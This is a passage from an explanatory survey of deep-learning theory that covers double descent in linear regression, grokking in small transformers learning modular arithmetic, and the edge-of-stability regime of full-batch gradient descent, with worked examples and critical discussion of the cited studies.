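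Their hypothesis identifies where test error could peak but doesn't predict whether it will, because near the threshold more complexity may either raise or lower test error. It also doesn't specify how wide this critical region is.

### The same curve in linear regression

The minimal setting is linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of p features. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, worked out several versions. In the simplest, the features are isotropic: they are independent, with mean zero and variance 1. The labels follow the rule

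y = x₁β₁ + … + xₚβₚ + ε

where β is the list of true weights, r² is the sum of their squares (the signal), and ε is random noise with variance σ². The learner sees n examples and estimates the weights as β̂. The ratio γ = p/n counts features per example. The excess error is the average squared gap between the prediction for a new input and the noiseless answer. With isotropic features, it equals the squared length of β̂ − β.

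If there are more features than examples, infinitely many weight vectors fit the data exactly, and the learner uses the one with the smallest sum of squares. Gradient descent reaches the same solution if it starts from zero, because each step adds a combination of training inputs to the weights, so the weights never move outside the span of those inputs.

The inputs form a matrix X with one row per example. For γ below 1, the usual least-squares formula gives β̂ − β = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε. The average squared length of this error is σ² times the sum of the diagonal entries of (XᵀX)⁻¹. For normally distributed features, this equals σ²p/(n − p − 1), which approaches σ²γ/(1 − γ) as n and p grow.

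For γ above 1, the n training inputs span only an n-dimensional slice of the p-dimensional space. The least-norm solution is zero outside the slice. A random slice contains, on average, a share n/p of the squared length of β, so the learner loses r²(1 − 1/γ) of the signal. The noise contributes the same expression as before with n and p swapped, which approaches σ²/(γ − 1). The excess error is therefore:

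σ²γ/(1 − γ) for γ < 1

r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) for γ > 1

With σ² = 1 and r² = 5, the formulas give the values below. The last column is for ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large weights.

| γ | Lost signal | Noise | Excess error | Excess error with the best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1.59 |
| 1.1 | 0.45 | 10 | 10.45 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 3.11 |
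| 10 | 4.5 | 0.11 | 4.61 | 4.59 |

A case with one example and one feature shows where the peak comes from. An exact fit gives β̂ = y/x = β + ε/x, so if x is 0.01 and the noise ε is 1, the estimate is off by 100. With many examples and about as many features, there is almost always some combination of features that barely varies across the training set, and an exact fit divides the noise by that tiny variation.

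Suppose the learner still has one example but now has 100 features. The noise part of the least-norm solution has squared length ε²/(x₁² + … + x₁₀₀²), or roughly ε²/100, because a sum of a hundred squares is hardly ever close to zero. With this many features, the learner also recovers only about 1% of the signal. As γ grows, the excess error approaches 5, the same as that of always predicting zero.

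The formulas also imply that more data can hurt. With 100 features, going from 50 examples to 90 raises the excess error from 3.5 to 9.5, and the error doesn't fall to 1 until there are 200 examples. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) is about this effect. Nakkiran and colleagues also found that some transformers translated worse when trained on more sentences.

### Why tuned regularization removes the peak

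Ridge regression minimizes the average squared training error plus λ times the sum of squared weights. Along a direction in which X has singular value s, an exact fit multiplies the noise by 1/s, while ridge regression multiplies it by s/(s² + nλ), which is small when s is tiny. For isotropic features the best penalty is λ = σ²γ/r². At γ = 1, where the unpenalized error is infinite, this penalty reduces it to about 1.8. Hastie and colleagues proved that a learner who doesn't know σ² or r² can do equally well in the limit by choosing λ with leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests each example on a model trained on all the others.

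Stopping gradient descent early has much the same effect as a ridge penalty, so it should remove the peak in networks too, and it mostly does. OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a summary of the 2019 experiments, describes double descent as appearing without early stopping or regularization. The paper reports one exception, in which residual networks trained on CIFAR-100 with clean labels kept their peak even when training stopped at the best moment.

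### When the larger model wins

The isotropic model reproduces the peak but not the benefit of larger models. In the table, no model above γ = 1 has an error close to that of the model at γ = 0.5. The first descent is also missing, and the excess error instead rises steadily from zero as γ grows from zero. This happens because the features contain the whole signal, however few there are, so a small model has no disadvantage. A small image network, by contrast, can't represent everything that distinguishes a cat from a dog.

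Hastie and colleagues therefore also studied a misspecified model, in which part of the signal depends on features the learner doesn't see. The hidden part acts as extra noise. Suppose its share of the signal is (1 + γ)^−1.5, so it shrinks as the learner gets more features. With the same r² and σ² as before, the excess error starts at 5 with no features and dips to 4.93 at γ = 0.1. It is 28.1 at γ = 0.9, 4.94 at γ = 2 and 4.33 at γ = 3.5. This is a full double descent, with the second low point modestly below the first. A tuned ridge penalty does better at every size, and it does best near γ = 1, where the unpenalized model does worst.

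The error keeps falling as the model grows only if the features have more structure. In another of their models, a few hidden factors determine the label, and each feature is a noisy reading of those factors. Every additional feature helps average out the reading noise, so past the threshold the excess error keeps falling as γ increases. In very large models of this kind, the best ridge penalty is zero even if the labels are noisy, because the noise in the features already acts like a penalty. Overfitting is benign in this case, but that depends on how the signal is spread among the features, so we can't tell from the parameter count alone whether a given model will behave this way.

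### Is the number of parameters the right measure?

In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) argue that double descent outside deep learning comes from plotting two ways of adding parameters on one axis. Belkin and colleagues had also shown the curve for decision trees, by letting a single tree grow more leaves and then, once it could grow no further, averaging more and more trees. Curth and colleagues varied the two separately. Adding leaves gave an ordinary U-shaped or L-shaped error curve, and adding trees lowered the error. The second descent began wherever they switched from adding leaves to adding trees.

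Something similar happens in linear regression. Until the number of features p reaches the number of training examples n, each new feature adds a direction for the learner to fit. Beyond that, the number of fitted directions stays at n, and new features only improve the choice of directions. Changing the order in which directions are added and improved can move the peak in test error, remove it or produce several peaks.

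They then replaced the parameter count with an effective parameter count. A linear regression's prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, and their measure is n times the sum of the squared weights, averaged over new inputs. The error curves fold back into U shapes when plotted against this measure. In the isotropic model, it equals n times the value in the table's noise column (since σ² = 1), so the models at γ = 0.5 and γ = 2 have the same effective parameter count.

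This is a good argument against treating the parameter count as a measure of complexity. But the new measure is essentially the variance in units of the noise, so it fits the explanation by Hastie and colleagues. Curth and colleagues call the two complementary and leave deep networks to future work.

### Did older theory already cover it?

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) traces double descent back to at least 1989 and argues that neither it nor benign overfitting required a new theory. One of his examples is a degree-150 polynomial with a penalty on each coefficient that grows with the power of x. It fits simple data with a simple curve but can also fit pure noise exactly.

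The formal part of his argument rests on an older kind of guarantee. Before seeing the data, give each possible model h a weight P(h), with higher weights for models that have shorter descriptions. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the n training examples, every model satisfies

test error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where "test error" means the expected error on new data. What matters here is the description length of the model that training found, and the size of the whole family plays no role. Suppose a network fits all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and can be compressed to 2,000 bits, so that P(h) is about 2^−2000. With δ = 0.05, its test error is at most about 12%. A network that has memorized 50,000 random labels needs at least some 166,000 bits, and the bound is then above 100% and says nothing. So this guarantee, unlike Rademacher complexity, does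 distinguish the two cases in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. For a real network with millions of parameters, Wilson cites a bound of 16.6% on CIFAR-10.

Wilson is right that the random-label result defeats only some of the classical theories. His bound has a different weakness as an explanation, because it requires training and compressing the network first. The regression formulas predict the whole curve from γ, r² and σ² before any training. Why larger networks end up with more compressible solutions is, in Wilson's words, "a fascinating open question". *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026) is one example of continuing research on the link to compression.

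Wilson also explains the second descent by a fall in effective dimensionality, roughly the number of directions in weight space that the data determine. Curth and colleagues had already objected that effective dimensionality does not fall in linear regression once p exceeds n. They seem to be right for the isotropic model. Effective dimensionality counts the large eigenvalues of XᵀX, and adding a feature can only increase the nonzero eigenvalues, so the count can't fall unless the features are also rescaled.

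### How much carries over to networks

If the regression account holds for networks, the peak should be at the interpolation threshold, grow with label noise and shrink with regularization. It should also be mostly variance, so averaging separately trained networks should help a lot near the threshold. Nakkiran and colleagues found all of these patterns, at least in many of their settings, but still called the mechanism in deep networks an open question.

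Lazy training also links linear regression to neural networks mathematically. In this regime, the weights of a very wide network barely move from their initial values, so the network is almost linear in its weights and training amounts to regression on fixed random features. Hastie and colleagues tested one nonlinear case, in which the features come from a random one-layer network, and got exactly the isotropic formulas for a certain class of activation functions. But practical networks usually learn their features during training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the regression model one of the cleanest solvable examples of double descent and lists feature learning among the things its formula leaves out.

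Other recent work uses linear models to study double descent during training. *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026) summarizes earlier derivations in which a model learns features with larger variance faster, and this difference in speed produces the second descent. Researchers have also studied double descent in new systems. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) examines a class of models that generate images, and *Shaping double descent in quantum extreme learning through model design* (2026) proves the regression result for normally distributed features.

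Large language models are the most important case without a peak. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) note that the peak generally doesn't appear when researchers plot the loss of language models or vision transformers against their size. They suggest that regularization is the reason, and use the case to question how relevant such phenomena are in practice (discussed in a later section). The regression account doesn't predict a peak for large language models anyway, because they usually train on more tokens than they have parameters and don't fit their training text exactly, so they never reach the threshold. The transformers that did show a peak were small translation models trained for many passes over at most 200,000 sentences.

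## Grokking: delayed generalization in modular arithmetic

Stopping training early mostly removes the double descent peak, but it would prevent grokking. In grokking, a network fits its training examples perfectly, fails on new ones for a long time, and then starts getting nearly all of them right, with no change to the data or training settings. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first described this in small transformers learning arithmetic tables.

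### Filling in half a table

Modular arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number p, much as a clock does with 12. Modulo 7, for example, 3 + 5 = 1. Power and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 parameters on equations of this kind. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so the input contained no information about order, such as that 4 comes after 3. The network had to work out the missing entries in the table of results from the entries it was trained on.

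Their best-known run used division modulo 97, where x/y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y (3/2 is 50, because 2 × 50 = 100, which is 3 more than 97). The network trained on a random half of the 9,312 possible equations and got almost all of them right in fewer than 1,000 steps. On the other half, it barely improved until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to do equally well. The test loss rose from roughly step 100 to step 100,000 before it fell, so this is also an extreme case of double descent during training.

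The delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. For a table of permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues found that near 25–30% of the table, removing one more percent of the data lengthened the median time to generalization by 40–50%. At that rate, removing five percent would make it five to eight times as long. With much more data, training and test accuracy rose together. Weight decay helped more than any other change to training they tried, and cut the data needed by more than half compared with most of the others. On some tables, the network never generalized. For x³ + xy² + y, it failed even when trained on 95% of the entries.

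### The algorithm the network learned

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that had learned addition modulo 113. They trained it with weight decay on 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs. It fitted those pairs quickly but generalized to the rest only after about 10,000 epochs.

The network had learned to add by rotating. If the numbers 0 to p − 1 sit at equal distances around a circle, then a corresponds to a turn of a/p, and adding b means turning by a further b/p. Full turns drop out automatically, just as multiples of p do in modular arithmetic. The network stores each position as a cosine and a sine, and it uses several circles at once. On circle number k, called the frequency, consecutive numbers are k steps apart instead of one. With w = 2πk/p, the calculation goes like this:

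1. The table that turns tokens into numbers supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention step and the small network after it combine these into cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each possible answer c, the last layer computes cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc), which equals cos(w(a+b−c)). It adds these up over the frequencies to get the score of c.

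Take p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5. At frequency 1, the cosine and sine are −0.901 and 0.434 for a, and −0.223 and −0.975 for b. Step 2 gives 0.623 and 0.782, which is the position of the number 1 on the circle. These are the contributions to the score of each answer:

| Answer c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
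| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

The right answer is the only value of c for which a + b − c is a multiple of 7, so only there does every cosine equal 1. One frequency would be enough in principle, but the right answer's lead over the runners-up would be only 0.38. The second frequency raises it to 1.60. Modulo 113, a single frequency gives a lead of just 0.0015, so it makes sense that the network uses several. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

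### How they checked it

Periodic patterns in the weights suggested this algorithm, but the best evidence comes from ablation. Nanda and colleagues decomposed the network's scores into waves of different frequencies. Deleting any one of the five key frequencies raised the loss considerably. Deleting everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest was slightly harmful noise. They also found ten directions in the activity of the hidden units, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, that carried the answer. Removing them raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

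Once they knew the final algorithm, they could go back and look for it in earlier versions of the network. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change gradually while the accuracy seems to stand still. The restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies remain, so it falls as the algorithm takes shape. The excluded loss is the training loss without the key frequencies, and it rises when the network stops relying on memorized answers. Together they split the run into three phases:

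- **Memorization**, up to epoch 1,400. The training loss and the excluded loss both fall, so the network is fitting the examples without the key frequencies.
- **Circuit formation**, epochs 1,400 to 9,400. The training and test losses hardly move, but the excluded loss rises and the restricted loss begins to fall. The network is building the algorithm while its memorized answers still spoil its results on new pairs.
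- **Cleanup**, epochs 9,400 to 14,000. Weight decay removes the memorized answers, and the test loss suddenly drops.

Most of the learning therefore happens before the jump. The jump also looks sharper because accuracy is plotted instead of loss, a problem discussed in a later section.

As Nanda and colleagues acknowledge, the two measures can't forecast when a network still in training will generalize, because computing them requires knowing the key frequencies of the finished network. The measures also need adapting for other tasks. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that a measure of how few frequencies dominate tracks grokking well for addition, but multiplication needs a measure that compares the cosine and sine parts.

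The general idea has held up better in other networks than the details have. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports that recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time, also use a few frequencies for modular addition. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews work in which different training settings led to different circuits for the same task. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) analyses how gradient descent finds such frequencies in a two-layer network that starts from random weights.

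### Weight decay and the cheaper solution

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, use weight decay to explain why the network generalizes so late. They suppose that a memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit compete, where a circuit is the machinery inside a network that carries out one method. Once the network gets all the training examples right, it can lower its loss further by raising the scores of the right answers, which takes larger weights. Weight decay in effect adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. If the memorizing circuit needs weights twice as large to produce the same scores, its penalty is four times as large. In their account, the network memorizes first because that is faster to learn, then gradually shifts to the generalizing circuit because it produces the same scores with smaller weights.

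A memorizing circuit needs more weight for every additional example, while the generalizing circuit's rotation algorithm handles new pairs with no extra weight. Below some critical dataset size, memorizing should therefore need less weight than generalizing. Varma and colleagues predicted that a network that had already grokked would therefore lose the ability to generalize if it continued training on a small enough part of the data. They observed this "ungrokking" in experiments. As they shrank the dataset, test accuracy fell from near 100% to near zero over a narrow range of sizes. The strength of weight decay didn't affect where this happened, as they had also predicted.

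They also looked for networks that ended up with a mixture of the two circuits. At least 6 of 200 runs near the critical size clearly settled at middling accuracy. This is weaker evidence for their theory, which allowed for such mixtures but did not require them.

The predictions are impressive, and few explanations in this field have been tested this way. But the theory relies on weight decay, and Power and colleagues had switched weight decay off for their million-step run. Varma and colleagues call their explanation incomplete for this reason and suggest that gradient descent may have a similar, weaker preference for solutions with small weights. They don't explain why the generalizing circuit is slower to learn.

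### Starting with weights that are too large

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, blamed the size of the initial weights. They measured it by the norm, the square root of the sum of all squared weights. In their picture, networks generalize well only if the norm is close to some value w_c, but can fit the training data at any norm above that. A network that starts too large quickly finds a nearby solution that fits the training examples, and then has to wait for weight decay to shrink it. If weight decay has strength γ and the norm starts at w₀, the wait is roughly

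t ≈ ln(w₀/w_c) / γ

so halving the weight decay doubles it. In a small test network that learned to imitate another network, the time to generalize was indeed inversely proportional to γ, while the time to fit the training examples didn't depend on it. Liu and colleagues could also nearly eliminate grokking on an addition task by holding the norm at a small value throughout training.

### From lazy to rich training

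For Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, the size of the weights matters only indirectly. Lazy training, as the previous section explained, amounts to linear regression on fixed random features. If w₀ now stands for the list of initial weights and f(w, x) for the output on input x, a lazy network stays close to

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

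The gradient at w₀ supplies the fixed features. In rich training, the weights move far enough to change the features, so the network can adapt them to the task.

In this view, grokking happens when a network first fits the training data lazily, with features that don't suit the task, and only later learns better ones. Kumar and colleagues controlled how lazy the training was by multiplying the network's output by a number α. If α is 1,000, the weights need to move only about a thousandth as far to change the output by a given amount, so the network can fit its training examples before its features have changed much.

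Their minimal setting is a two-layer network that learns a quadratic function, y = ½(β·x)², where x is a list of D random numbers and β is a fixed direction. A network that keeps its initial features needs on the order of D² examples to learn this function, but one that learns the direction β may need only roughly D. With a number of examples between these two, a lazy start should produce grokking. It did, and a larger α lengthened the delay while a small α removed it. They used plain gradient descent without weight decay.

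They then varied α in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied, keeping its original optimizer and loss, and could again lengthen the delay or eliminate it. Adjusting α also removed the delay from a network trained on handwritten digits, without any change to the initial weights. This result bears on the explanation by Liu and colleagues, because large initial weights are one of several ways to make a network lazy. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) accordingly treats grokking as a case of poor initialization, which researchers can avoid by starting the network in the rich regime.

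### When the arithmetic runs out of digits

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, noticed that once a classifier gives the right answer the highest score, it can lower its loss just by scaling up all its scores. Most classifiers turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives answer c the probability e^(z_c) divided by the sum of e^z over all the answers, where z is an answer's score. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the right answer's probability. If two answers have scores 2 and 0 and the first is right, the loss is 0.127. Doubling both scores lowers it to 0.018 without changing which answer scores highest.

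A network that already fits all its training examples can keep lowering its loss by scaling up its weights. Prieto and colleagues found that soon after the networks fit their training data, the updates pointed largely in this useless direction. Eventually the scores become so large that the computer can't add the exponentials correctly. If the right answer's score leads by 20, for example, the sum is proportional to 1 + 0.000000002, which the standard 32-bit format rounds to 1. The loss is then exactly zero, the gradient for the right answer's score is also zero, and learning stalls, sometimes before the network has generalized at all.

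They tested this by using 64-bit numbers in the softmax, which delayed the failure and let test accuracy climb further. They also replaced the exponential with a function that grows linearly for positive scores. This produced grokking without weight decay on 40% of the addition table, where the ordinary softmax left the network at chance level. Finally, they built an optimizer that removes the part of each gradient that points along the current weights. With it, a transformer learned subtraction modulo 113 in under 400 steps without first overfitting.

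This helps explain why weight decay seemed necessary in some experiments and not in others. With more data, overfitting is harder and the numerical failure comes later, so a network may generalize before it stops learning. That fits the results of Power and colleagues, who trained on half of their table's entries, and Nanda and colleagues, who trained on 30% and found that their networks never grokked without regularization.

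### What separates the explanations

Grokking can't require a falling weight norm, because the norm rose during grokking in Kumar and colleagues' experiments without weight decay and in Prieto and colleagues' experiments with the modified softmax. These results count against the simple version of Liu and colleagues' explanation and against weight decay as a general cause. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still describes the norm's causal role as unclear.

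Other results are also hard to reconcile with the lazy-to-rich explanation. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, observed grokking in linear regression, which has no internal features to learn. They also induced it on algorithmic data by adding irrelevant dimensions to the input. Prieto and colleagues removed the delay by changing how the numbers were encoded. When they replaced the usual code for each number, a list of 113 entries with a single 1, with a random list of 14 zeros and ones, training and test accuracy rose together. So modular addition doesn't produce a delay by itself, and the delay depends on how easily the network can memorize the examples as they are encoded.

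The explanations are probably mostly about different questions. Laziness explains why many networks start with a solution that doesn't generalize, circuit efficiency explains which solution they end up with under weight decay, and the softmax failure explains why some networks never reach that solution. Laziness alone wouldn't predict ungrokking, for instance, since the network has already learned good features by then. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) combines two of these ideas mathematically, with training first converging quickly to the lazy solution and then drifting slowly towards the rich one. There is no generally accepted formula for the length of the delay. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) still calls the problem unresolved before proposing a formula.

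### Does it happen in realistic training?

Even in small networks, the delay disappears unless model size, weight decay and the amount of data are just right, according to Google PAIR, a research group that publishes interactive explanations. Liu and colleagues produced grokking on more ordinary tasks, but they had to adjust the training setup to get it. For handwritten digits, they used 1,000 of the 60,000 training images and enlarged the initial weights. For film reviews, they used 1,000 reviews and initial weights six times the usual size, and even then the improvement was gradual. With standard initial weights, the delay did not appear on the film reviews or on a third task, predicting a property of molecules.

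Jeffares and van der Schaar conclude that grokking is an edge case with little direct relevance to practice, and that attempts to find its standard form in realistic settings have failed. In *Too Big to Think* (2025), a transformer with about 10 million parameters trained on simple arithmetic for 1.5 million steps got about 98% of the kinds of problem it had seen in training right, but none of the 40 held-out ones. This was a single run, so it shows only that long training doesn't guarantee generalization.

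Grokking is harder to identify in large language models, because they usually train on each text about once and have no small training set to fit perfectly. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) therefore redefined memorization and generalization in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, which examines ten saved versions of OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. They counted a training text as memorized once the model's loss on it was low and stayed close to its final value, and they measured generalization by accuracy on benchmark questions after light fine-tuning. They grouped texts by when the model memorized them and questions by when it began to answer them consistently, then matched the groups by similarity of content. In the matched groups they show, accuracy jumped well after the loss had flattened. They call this local grokking, and say that the original kind, where most of the data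 goes through the transition together, can't be found in language-model pretraining.

The evidence for even the local kind is weak. Choosing a group of questions because the model began to answer them correctly at a certain step guarantees a jump in accuracy at that step. A low loss on a text also doesn't mean that the model has memorized it, since the text may just be easy to predict. OLMoE sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, and Li and colleagues found that the similarity between the routes for different texts rose closely with benchmark accuracy. But with at most ten points per curve, almost any two quantities that change steadily will correlate.

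Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, criticize that study for relying on fine-tuning and lacking a separate validation set. They trained their own models, with 35 to 130 million parameters, on about 200 million tokens of web text, and tested whether the models preferred grammatical sentences to nearly identical ungrammatical ones. They split the test sentences by whether the decisive phrase had appeared word for word in the training text. For five grammatical patterns, the models reached 80% accuracy on sentences whose phrase had appeared there before they reached it on the rest. Random splits of the same sizes rarely produced such a large gap.

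This is a better design, and it shows that exposure is associated with earlier success. But phrases that occur in the training text are probably also made of more common words, and a random split doesn't control for that. Muckatira and colleagues also selected patterns strictly, keeping only those that the models learned at a measurable pace and dropping a sixth eligible one because it showed no delay. Everything happened within 2,000 steps, with accuracy measured every 100, so the delay must have been far smaller than the thousandfold one in modular division. Neither study shows a language model that fits its training data perfectly, fails on new data, and later succeeds on it.

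### What the case was good for

The work on grokking has been useful well beyond modular arithmetic. It gave researchers a complete, tested description of an algorithm that a transformer learned, and an example of gradual change hidden behind a sudden jump. The distinction between lazy and rich training also matters in networks that never grok, and Simon and colleagues list it among the simplifying limits on which they hope to build a general theory.

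The case also bears on the random-label puzzle from the previous section. Varma and colleagues suggest that networks able to memorize their data may still generalize because, with enough examples and some weight decay, a general rule needs smaller weights than memorizing the examples does. They have shown this only for small algorithmic tasks, where two clearly separate solutions compete. A language model needs many circuits, such as those for spelling, grammar and arithmetic. Varma and colleagues expect these to differ widely in the weights they need and how fast they are learned, which would make any overall transition less sharp.

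## The edge of stability: gradient descent without noise

The experiments on grokking simplified the task and the network. Other work keeps ordinary networks and real photographs but simplifies the training rule. Full-batch gradient descent uses the whole training set at each step instead of a random batch, which removes the noise that random batches cause. Hardly anyone trains networks this way, because each step takes so much computation. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) used full-batch gradient descent to find a regularity that Simon and colleagues now list among the simple empirical laws of deep learning, in a table alongside Hooke's and Ohm's laws.

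### Where the threshold comes from

The regularity concerns sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss at the current weights. Take a loss with a single weight, L(w) = ½λw², where λ is the curvature. The minimum is at zero and the gradient is λw, so a step of gradient descent gives

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηλwₜ = (1 − ηλ)wₜ

Each step multiplies the error, meaning the distance from the minimum, by 1 − ηλ. Once λ exceeds 2/η, this factor is below −1, so the weight jumps across the minimum and lands further away than it started. With a learning rate of 0.02, the threshold is 100:

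| Curvature λ | Factor per step | Weight after 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps | Distance after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | −0.8 | 1, −0.8, 0.64, −0.51 | 0.01 |
| 100 | −1 | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1 |
| 110 | −1.2 | 1, −1.2, 1.44, −1.73 | 38 |

A quadratic loss with many weights has a separate curvature along each of a set of perpendicular directions, and gradient descent changes the error along each direction independently. Training diverges if the curvature along any one of these directions is above 2/η.

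A quadratic function approximates the loss of a neural network near any point. This suggests that gradient descent can only work where the sharpness is below 2/η.

### What networks do instead

Cohen and colleagues trained a small network on 5,000 photographs from CIFAR-10 and measured its sharpness during training. After a brief dip at the start, the sharpness kept rising, a pattern they call progressive sharpening. At a learning rate of 0.01, it reached the threshold of 200. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, and the swings grew, as in the last row of the table. About 215 steps later, the loss jumped.

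The network's loss came back down instead of growing without limit, as it would have on a quadratic. Over the long run it kept falling, with many short rises. The sharpness stopped climbing and hovered at or just above 200. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability.

They found it in eleven networks of different designs, each trained with two loss functions, in standard image networks trained on all of CIFAR-10, and in a transformer trained on text. The plateau moved with the learning rate as the formula predicts. When they lowered the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 mid-run, the sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped only when the network was back at the edge. With the common form of momentum, the threshold from the quadratic calculation is (2 + 2β)/η, where β is the share of the previous step that carries over. The sharpness levelled off at that value.

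Jastrzębski and colleagues had come close to this result in 2020. They conjectured that stochastic gradient descent increases sharpness for as long as training remains stable, but they ran no full-batch experiments. With random batches, the sharpness doesn't settle at a value anyone can compute from the learning rate. Removing the noise let experimenters check the conjecture against a specific number.

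### Why this contradicted the textbooks

Many proofs that gradient descent works start from a result called the descent lemma. If the sharpness never exceeds ℓ, one step lowers the loss by at least

½η(2 − ηℓ) · ‖∇L‖²

where ‖∇L‖ is the length of the gradient. This is positive only if η is below 2/ℓ, and it is largest at η = 1/ℓ. The conventional advice was therefore to keep the learning rate below 2 divided by the sharpness, and ideally to set it to 1 divided by the sharpness. At the edge of stability, a network violates the first condition for most of its training, so the lemma no longer guarantees any progress.

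A small enough learning rate would keep training below the threshold, but training can then take many more steps. When Cohen and colleagues trained VGG, a standard image network, with extremely small steps, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. A learning rate that is stable throughout would therefore have to be below 2/2,227.6, or about 0.0009. They calculated that training would then take at least 16,622 steps, compared with 329 at a learning rate of 0.16. Setting the learning rate to 1 divided by the current sharpness at every step also did clearly worse than fixing it at 1 divided by the initial sharpness, even though the fixed rate often made the loss go up.

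The VGG network used batch normalization. Santurkar and colleagues had found that batch normalization makes the loss smoother early in training, but in this network it evidently didn't stop the sharpness from later rising by a factor of more than 350.

### How oscillation lowers the sharpness

The quadratic approximation goes wrong because it treats the curvature as fixed. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, showed that the oscillation itself reduces the curvature. Suppose the weights have swung a distance x away from a central point w̄, along the sharpest direction u. The gradient there is approximately

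∇L(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S

where S is the sharpness and ∇S points in the direction in which the sharpness rises fastest. The first term is the ordinary gradient at the centre. The second sends the weights back across the valley, and because it changes sign with x, it roughly cancels over two steps. The third contains x², which is positive on both sides of the valley, so its effect accumulates. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so this term pushes the weights towards lower sharpness. It comes from the third derivatives of the loss, which the standard analysis leaves out.

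A loss with only two weights reproduces the whole process:

L(x, y) = ½(100 + y)x² − 4y

The curvature along x is 100 + y. Because of the −4y term, the loss falls as y grows, so gradient descent pushes the curvature up, as in progressive sharpening. With a learning rate of 0.02, one step gives

x → −(1 + 0.02y)x

y → y + 0.02(4 − ½x²)

These equations have the same form as the simplified ones of Damian and colleagues, who divide the cycle into four stages:

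| Stage | Size of swing | Curvature | One step multiplies the swing by | One step changes the curvature by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive sharpening | 0.3 | 97 | 0.94 | +0.08 |
| Blowup | 0.3 | 103 | 1.06 | +0.08 |
| Self-stabilization | 7 | 103 | 1.06 | −0.41 |
| Return to stability | 7 | 97 | 0.94 | −0.41 |

While the swings are small, the curvature slowly rises past 100. The swings then grow, and once they exceed about 2.8, ½x² exceeds 4 and the curvature starts to fall. When the curvature drops below 100, the swings shrink and the cycle starts again. If time runs continuously instead of in steps, a change of variables turns these equations into a standard predator-prey model. The cycle through the four states in the table then keeps the curvature between about 95 and 105.

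Meanwhile, gradient descent keeps making progress in all the other directions. Damian and colleagues proved, under conditions they checked in experiments, that it stays close to the path of a procedure that lowers the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. The learning rate therefore also limits how sharp a region the network can end up in.

Their proof assumes that progressive sharpening occurs and that only one direction reaches the threshold. In real networks, several directions are often at the threshold at once.

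### Replacing the zigzag with a smooth path

With several unstable directions, the swings interact and the exact path is often chaotic. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, therefore gave up on predicting the individual steps and predicted their local average. Over a short stretch of training, the average of x is zero, but the average of x² is some positive number σ². Averaging the expansion of the gradient gives a smooth path, the central flow:

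dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

The second term is a penalty on curvature. To find σ², they used the observation that the sharpness stays at the threshold. With one unstable direction, only one value keeps it exactly there:

σ² = 2(−∇L · ∇S) / ‖∇S‖²

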